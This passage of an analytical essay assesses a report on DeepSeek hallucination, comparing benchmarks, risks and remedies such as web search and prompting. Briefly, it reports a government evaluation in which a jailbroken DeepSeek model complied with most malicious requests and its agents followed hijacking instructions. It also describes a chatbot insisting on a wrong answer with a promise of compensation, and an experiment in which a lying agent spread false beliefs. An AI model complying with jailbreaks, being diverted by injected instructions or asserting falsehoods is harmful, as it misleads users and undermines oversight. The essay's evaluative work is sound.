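Zhang says reasoning can either reduce or increase hallucination. It can reduce hallucination because a model that works through several steps is less likely to guess at a mathematical result, and can connect parts of the context and rule out distracting options.

Zhang also gives three ways in which reasoning can increase hallucination. A model may extend a pattern too far. For example, given that a scientist invented a technology in 1990, it may add a false claim that the scientist won a Nobel Prize in 1995. It may also be overconfident, giving a plausible wrong answer where a weaker model would say "I don't know". Or it may reason correctly from a false premise. R1's answer about Li Kui fits the third, although V3 and Qwen2.5-Max accepted the same premise.

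This account is weak because it fits any result. Zhang can attribute a better result to reasoning correcting R1's errors and a worse one to reasoning making it overreach. To test the account, we would need to know in advance which effect should be stronger on a given task, and Zhang doesn't say.

As evidence for the harmful side, Zhang cites hallucination rates of 3.9% for V3 and 14.3% for R1 from Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a company's own documents, had both models summarise articles. It then used its own detection program, HHEM, to check whether each article supported its summary.

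The tests measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the team's factual test, in which R1 did better. The team checked whether answers were true (factual hallucination, in Zhang's terms), while Vectara checked whether summaries stayed within their source (faithfulness hallucination). A model that knows more facts can still be more likely to add facts that aren't in the source.

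Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* suggests that R1 added true information that wasn't in the text it was given. Given a short text about the television show *Weekly Idol* and its two hosts, R1 described the show as South Korean. That is correct and would earn credit in a factual quiz, but the text didn't mention the country.

To see how common such additions were, five people reviewed 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. But 33 of R1's and seven of V3's were benign, meaning that common knowledge or logic supported the addition. That leaves 13 harmful cases for R1 and 12 for V3. Because Vectara chose only pairs on which HHEM's verdicts differed, these numbers don't measure how often either model adds harmful errors in general.

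Vectara also tested whether reasoning caused R1's higher hallucination rate. When it gave V3 the reasoning that R1 had written for the same article, V3's rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. Adding "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's prompt lowered it to 1.5%. So reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Vectara suspects R1's training is the cause but hasn't shown this.

The gap between R1 and V3 depends heavily on the judge. Vectara also used pairs of large language models as judges, which put R1's hallucination rate between 3.1% and 4.4% and V3's between 2.0% and 3.0%. Zhang quotes only the HHEM figures, which show by far the largest gap. HHEM may have been right to flag more, since it agreed with the human reviewers on 88% of R1's summaries in the 50 pairs, while a language model with a simple prompt agreed on 14%. But Vectara has a commercial interest in HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM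 Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, cites the known limits of automated detection as a reason for Vectara's further work on measurement. Vectara has since moved to a larger and harder set of documents, so R1's 14.3% isn't comparable with rates on its newer leaderboard.

Both tests also cover only the final text. Liu and colleagues examined the reasoning too, and found that OpenAI's o1 chose the right answer to 36 of their 50 questions but hallucinated in its reasoning for 22 of those 36. Someone who reads a model's reasoning to check its answer could come across errors that neither Zhang nor Vectara would have counted.

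### The Hong Kong scores

Independent results from September 2025 show the same split between facts and faithfulness. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025) ranks 37 models on how well they avoid hallucination. Higher scores are better here, unlike in Zhang's and Vectara's tables.

| Model | Factual score | Faithfulness score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
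| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 57 | 88 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 80 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 68 | 60 |

The factual tasks involved finding information, spotting false facts and recognising contradictory premises, so they resemble the Li Kui question. R1 scored three points higher than V3 on these tasks, which agrees with Zhang's result, and twelve points lower on faithfulness, which agrees with Vectara's. Doubao scored higher than both DeepSeek models on both measures and was the best Chinese model overall. These results make Zhang's ranking of the three models more credible, though the versions may differ and the scores don't convert into hallucination rates.

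HKU Business School also concludes that reasoning models are better at avoiding hallucination, but the results in its table are mixed. Claude 4 Opus and Qwen 3 scored higher in their "thinking" versions than in their ordinary ones, while Doubao 1.5 Pro and Grok 3 scored lower. As with R1, the effect of reasoning seems to depend on the model and the task.

### Hallucination rates in late 2026

All four models in Zhang's tests are now well out of date. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes some of the most current figures. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's benchmark of factual knowledge, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

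Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate differently from Zhang, as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. By this definition, a model that got 29.67% of Zhang's questions wrong and the rest right would have a rate of 100%.

By this measure, DeepSeek's models did badly in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gives rates of 94% for V4 Pro and 96% for V4 Flash in April. When they lacked an answer, they nearly always gave one anyway. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a July update to V4 Flash lowered its rate to 84% but left its accuracy unchanged at 37%.

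These figures can be converted into something closer to Zhang's measure. The updated V4 Flash failed to give a correct answer to 63% of the questions and gave a wrong answer to 84% of those, so it was wrong on about 53% of all questions. This matches the benchmark's published net score of −16, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong (37 − 53). The table gives similar calculations for other models, with "about" marking derived values.

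| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong, out of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | Original | about 43% | about 53% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July | Original | 37% | about 53% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |

The DeepSeek models were wrong 53% of the time, far more often than the others, even though they had the easier question set. Zhang had earlier measured V3 at 29.67%, but on different and probably easier questions, so the higher rate doesn't mean that DeepSeek has got worse.

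Models that know more also don't always guess less. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in this comparison, but when it failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon knew less but usually declined to answer rather than guess, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks the newer Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy in mid-November and GPT-6.2 Astra second, but ranking high for accuracy doesn't imply a low hallucination rate.

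DeepSeek has replaced both of its models in the table. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* describes large gains in coding for the August version of V4 Pro, and Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) covers the October release of V4.1 Flash. The rates from April and July may not hold for either release, and better coding or greater speed doesn't guarantee that a model will respond "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

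## Are the report's warnings and remedies sound?

Several later cases support Zhang's warning that false AI text would spread through the Chinese internet. The remedies are less reliable. Web search removed only about one error in six on the team's factual questions, and one recommended prompt specifies a setting that a user can't change by typing. The report also misstates a case about medical transcripts.

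### Four warnings

Zhang lists four risks on one slide, with no data for any of them. The first is pollution. Zhang warns that because DeepSeek is popular and easy to use, its output will flood the Chinese internet, where false statements will accumulate and may enter the training data of later models.

Users soon reported false output from DeepSeek. In March 2025 TechNode described a user who tried a DeepSeek-based analysis tool from the fintech firm Tiger Brokers. The tool attributed 55% of Alibaba's revenue to e-commerce, "peaking at 80%", and more than 20% to cloud services. The user checked these figures against Alibaba's financial reports and found that the model had made them up. The same month, China Youth Daily reported that a hashtag on how to stop DeepSeek inventing references had trended, and that people had complained of invented laws.

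Those users caught the errors themselves, but in July 2025 news outlets reported a fake apology from DeepSeek as real, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Wang Yibo Highlights Risks of Model Hallucination* (2025). Chatbots had produced the apology, along with a fake court judgment and false claims linking the actor Wang Yibo to a criminal case. The headlines the OECD collected disagree about the cause. Several blame hallucination, while one says fans coaxed the chatbot into writing the apology.

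By 2026, people were selling deliberate interference with what AI assistants tell consumers, which state media call "AI poisoning" (AI投毒) (China Media Project, 2026). For a programme on 15 March, the state broadcaster CCTV had an industry insider invent a smart wristband called Apollo-9, with "quantum-entanglement sensors". Off-the-shelf software wrote more than ten promotional articles and posted two of them. Two hours later, a chatbot was recommending the wristband to older users, with one of those articles as its source, according to the text of the broadcast on Huanqiu (环球网).

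This supports the first half of Zhang's warning but not the part about training data. The chatbot found the article by searching, and two hours is far too short to retrain a model. At a forum in June 2025, Shi Lin of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the law scholar Wu Shenkuo raised the same concern about training data. Global Times' account of the forum includes no measurement of the problem from either of them.

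The second risk is a loss of trust. Zhang expects people who can't tell true answers from false ones to develop lasting doubts about AI in fields such as medicine and law. Some evidence supports this. In a survey quoted by Global Times, the most common complaint about AI applications was inaccurate or false content, at 42.2%. Some users also trusted chatbots less after the CCTV programme, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). But Doubao alone had about 155 million weekly users in December 2025, so the complaints had not kept people away.

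Trusting chatbots too much has caused more visible trouble than trusting them too little. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. The chatbot generated replies insisting that the address was right, promising 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and inviting the user to sue. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts now consider whether the developer was at fault. A false answer alone is therefore unlikely to win damages, so much of the checking is left to users.

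The third risk concerns alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend, including by refusing harmful requests. Zhang says DeepSeek has done less of this than the makers of closed models, and that anyone can misuse an openly released model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* later provided strong evidence of weak safeguards. When testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a common technique for getting round refusals, R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

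The announcement is openly political, and the US commerce secretary declares in it that "American AI dominates". Still, a gap between 94% and 8% is hard to attribute to bias. Openness alone doesn't explain the gap either, because gpt-oss, one of the four American models, is also openly available. The results may not apply to DeepSeek's current models, since NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost. They also concern misuse, which is separate from hallucination, since a model could refuse every harmful request and still invent court cases.

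The last risk is that false information will set off chain reactions in automated systems, such as those for financial analysis or industrial control. Zhang gives no example. The closest later evidence is *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, an experiment on AI agents that the technology outlet Jiqizhixin (2026) described in November. One agent promoted false statements to five others, which could exchange messages, keep notes, search a simulated web and publish articles on it. Before this contact, the ten models tested accepted at most 9.1% of the statements when asked directly. After ten rounds, they accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and the network.

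In a further trial with two small models, the researchers silenced the dishonest agent after five rounds. Five rounds later, average acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point. So errors can spread between connected AI programs and persist after their source is silenced. But the experiment relied on an agent that lied deliberately, included no DeepSeek model and didn't involve machinery or money.

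### What web search changed

Zhang offers ordinary users three remedies: web search, a second model and better prompts. The slides give test results only for web search. The table shows these results as counts calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Test | Hallucinations, search off | Hallucinations, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 everyday prompts | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 everyday prompts | 3 | 0 |
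| DeepSeek-V3 | 300 factual questions | 89 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 300 factual questions | 67 | 57 |

The everyday counts are too small to provide strong evidence. On the factual questions, V3's hallucination rate fell from 29.67% to 24.67% and R1's from 22.33% to 19%. If the samples are treated as independent, these drops give *z* values of about 1.4 and 1.0, well below the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance.

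A paired comparison could be more favourable, since each model presumably answered the same questions with and without search. V3's improvement would pass the threshold if search introduced no more than 21 new errors, and R1's if it introduced no more than eight, but Zhang doesn't report how many errors search introduced or corrected. Search probably helped a little, since all four counts fell, but V3 still got about a quarter of the factual questions wrong.

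Search gives a model text to work from, which helps most when the answer is recent or obscure. The model can still choose a bad page, misread a good one or accept a false premise in the question. In the Apollo-9 case, the falsehood reached chatbots through search. The Star reported that chatbots were still offering the wristband to some users a day after the broadcast, although most later corrected their answers. Qing Xiao, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper that niche topics are especially easy to manipulate because AI has so little other material on them.

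Web search is therefore most useful for finding pages for the user to read. Lily Li, a travel saleswoman in Beijing interviewed for the same article, uses Doubao and DeepSeek to compare hotels and attractions, then checks the details on official websites. The same check would have exposed Apollo-9, which had no manufacturer.

### Asking a second model

The next remedy is to have another model review DeepSeek's answer, but the team's own results show how this can fail. When asked which song contained the lines praising Mao, V3 and Doubao both named "On Beijing's Golden Mountain" (北京的金山上), which Zhang marks as wrong. A user who checked V3 against Doubao, the most accurate of the four models, would have thought the wrong answer was confirmed. R1 and Qwen2.5-Max each named a different song, so checking against either would at least have raised a doubt.

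A second model helps less the more its errors overlap with the first model's. If V3 and Doubao erred independently, both would be wrong on about 17 of the 300 questions (0.297 × 0.19 × 300). If Doubao erred only where V3 did, both would be wrong on 57. An answer is well worth investigating when the models disagree, but their agreement is weak evidence that it is true.

Putting the original question to the second model is probably better than showing it the first model's answer. In the experiment Jiqizhixin described, agents rejected most false statements when asked directly but accepted many more after reading what others had written. A reliable source can settle a question of fact, which a second chatbot usually can't, yet in the closing summary Zhang recommends comparing several AI answers "or" authoritative sources, as if either were enough.

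### Prompts that set limits or demand checks

Zhang also gives nine prompt techniques, six that limit the answer and three that make the model examine it. In the best one, the user pastes in a passage from a report, asks for an analysis based on it and requires the model to link each point to the passage. The user can then compare the answer with the passage.

Another prompt tells the model to answer from the Chinese Pharmacopoeia and to state that there is no reliable data if the information is unclear. Permission to decline is valuable for models that rarely do so. But naming a book doesn't supply its text, so the model may still attribute claims to the book that it doesn't contain. A third prompt tells the model to answer "as a clinical medicine expert", which gives it no new information.

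In China Youth Daily's article, the AI-tools researcher Tian Wei similarly recommends restricting the sources, labelling speculation, listing established facts before analysing them and forbidding guesses. The article gives no test results for these techniques either.

The self-checking prompts have a more serious flaw, because some ask the model for more facts. In one, the user asks whether quantum entanglement can prove that the soul exists, then has the model check its answer against mainstream physics, the number of related papers in the past five years and whether repeatable experiments exist. A model without search can't count recent papers, so this check may lead it to invent a number. Another prompt requires three authoritative sources for whatever the model has just claimed, which carries the same risk as Tao's request for five policies.

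General reminders also seem to do less than specific corrections. Jiqizhixin reports that in the agent experiment, one small model accepted 84.4% of the false statements with no protection and 79.7% after a reminder to think independently. Articles rebutting the statements reduced the figure to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every agent reduced it to 27.8%. Corrections probably work better because they give the model information that a reminder doesn't, which is also true in an ordinary chat. The effects may differ in size there, though, because nobody is deliberately lying to the model.

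One of Zhang's closing tips, which needs no special wording, is to be more careful the more detailed an answer is, since models can invent a paper's title and authors. The report opens with a good example, a reply in which DeepSeek claims that a leading bank used DeepSeek to cut bad loans by 4.2 percentage points. Readers could also apply the tip to the unsourced percentages in the team's Dividends guide.

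### "Temperature=0.3"

The sixth limiting technique is to ask for an answer in a "rigorous mode" with "temperature=0.3". Temperature is a number that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The model gives each possible next word *i* a score *s*ᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*)

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores. Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.3, the more likely word's probability rises to about 94%. Cohere's *Temperature* recommends low values for tasks with a correct answer, so the idea behind the tip is reasonable. But if the more likely word is wrong, a low temperature makes the model make that mistake more often.

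The larger problem is that typing the number into a chat doesn't change the setting. The software applies the temperature after the model has calculated its scores, and the prompt is only text that the model reads. The phrase might make the tone more cautious, as "be rigorous" might.

DeepSeek's documentation gives more reasons to doubt the tip. Even when programmers set the temperature properly for its reasoning model, DeepSeek accepted the value but ignored it. DeepSeek fixed the temperature at 0.6 in the web and app versions of R1. It set the temperature at 0.3 for the version of V3 released in March 2025, a month after the report, so users of that chatbot already had the value Zhang tells them to request. The best value also varies by model. DeepSeek recommends 1.0 for V4 Pro, according to Together AI.

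### The table of risky uses

Zhang rates eleven uses of AI by their risk of hallucination and suggests a safeguard for each.

| Rating | Uses | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Predicting future events; proving unsolved conjectures; comforting seriously ill people who ask about treatment; medical diagnosis; advice on buying shares | State that a forecast is a forecast; make clear that the answer isn't professional medical advice; show past returns |
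| High | Continuing unfinished literary classics; tracing an executive's early career; long conversations about complex procedures; legal advice | Check each step; recheck key facts; name the jurisdiction and quote the law |
| Medium | Writing successive chapters of a novel; citing conflicting versions of experimental data | Check consistency between chapters; compare the points of conflict |

The table is a sensible list of uses that call for care, but its ratings don't separate how often a model will be wrong from how much harm an error would do. A false statement about an executive's first job may be more likely than a false diagnosis and do far less harm. The slides give no error rates by use, although the factual test covered health and several other fields. Some safeguards, such as an external knowledge base or a mechanism that interrupts the model, are for developers to build rather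 than ordinary users.

Two scholars at the June forum supported treating hallucination differently depending on how a model is used. Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, argued that it does little harm in casual chat but can do great harm in a court judgment, a diagnosis or a self-driving car. According to Global Times, Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law traces the problem to people who give models unsuitable tasks and don't review the results, and wants humans to keep the final decision in finance and medicine. Her argument also concerns whether to give a model the task at all, which most of the safeguards in the table don't address.

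### Checking the report's own examples

One of the report's opening cases is Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. Zhang says that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems use it. According to Zhang, hallucinations appeared in about half of a sample of over 100 hours of transcripts, and in nearly all of more than 26,000 automatically transcribed medical records, where they seriously harmed patients' health.

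The numbers match those in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, an Associated Press investigation by Burke and Schellmann (2024), but Zhang has combined separate findings. The 26,000 transcripts belonged to a single developer, who had made them with Whisper, and the article doesn't describe them as medical. The clinicians use a different product, which the company Nabla built on Whisper and adapted to medical language. The article also doesn't establish serious harm to patients. It says the effect of AI transcripts on them is hard to know, because consultations are confidential, and Nabla's tool deletes the original audio.

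Burke and Schellmann also cite a study that found 187 hallucinations in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets, or about 1.4 per 100. Short, clear snippets leave less room for error than long recordings, so this doesn't contradict the developer's experience, but it does show how much a rate depends on what is being counted. The danger in hospitals was real, and OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". But a reader of the slides would wrongly believe that someone had checked 26,000 medical records and found nearly all of them corrupted.

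The later slides make three claims about scientific discovery:

- David Baker's team used AI hallucination to design new proteins and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
- A team at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) used AI to design a catheter that cut the number of bacteria swimming upstream by a factor of 100.
- DeepMind found that unrealistic boundaries drawn by an AI when dividing up images helped self-driving systems to recognise objects in fog and heavy rain.

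The text of the slides cites no paper for any of them. Baker did share the 2024 prize, but for computational protein design as a whole, which his group was doing long before it used AI in this way. The DeepMind claim is the hardest to follow up, because Zhang names no researcher and gives no date or measured improvement.

### Does hallucination have creative value?

Zhang uses these examples to argue that hallucination can be a source of discovery as well as error. The argument is strongest where people test what the model proposes, a process Zhang describes as "crazy ideas" followed by "rational screening". If each of an AI's catheter designs independently has a 1% chance of working, a laboratory that tests 500 of them has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The failed designs take time and materials, but the tests show which ones they are.

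Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question has no such screening. They usually get one answer and may act on it. In the report's example, a person with diabetes who is told to replace sugar with honey can test that advice only by trying it on themselves.

The argument also relies on a different meaning of "hallucination". A new protein design is neither a factual nor a faithfulness hallucination in Zhang's sense, and neither is an invented game character. Elsewhere in the report, Zhang explains that music is largely free of hallucination because it has no clear factual basis, and the same reasoning would exempt most of the creative examples. These examples show that it is useful for a model to produce things that don't exist yet, but not that it is useful for a model to present false things as true.

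Other Chinese commentators have defended the view that hallucination can aid creativity. Wu Shenkuo told the June forum that it threatens trust and security but may also bring new creativity to art and research. Another expert, whom Global Times doesn't name, called it a "birthmark" of generative AI and said the models can't be creative without it. The link may be real, since a system that can only repeat its sources can't propose anything new. But that doesn't mean a model must state its guesses as facts.

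Scholars who work with students were more worried. Lu Jiayin, a journalism professor at Renmin University, warned in China Youth Daily that invented academic results could distort young people's understanding of scientific method and weaken their training in forming and testing hypotheses. The creative argument relies on that training, because without it nobody screens the AI output. Song Linze of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications advised students to treat AI output as a starting point, then consult authoritative sources, compare different views or ask an expert.
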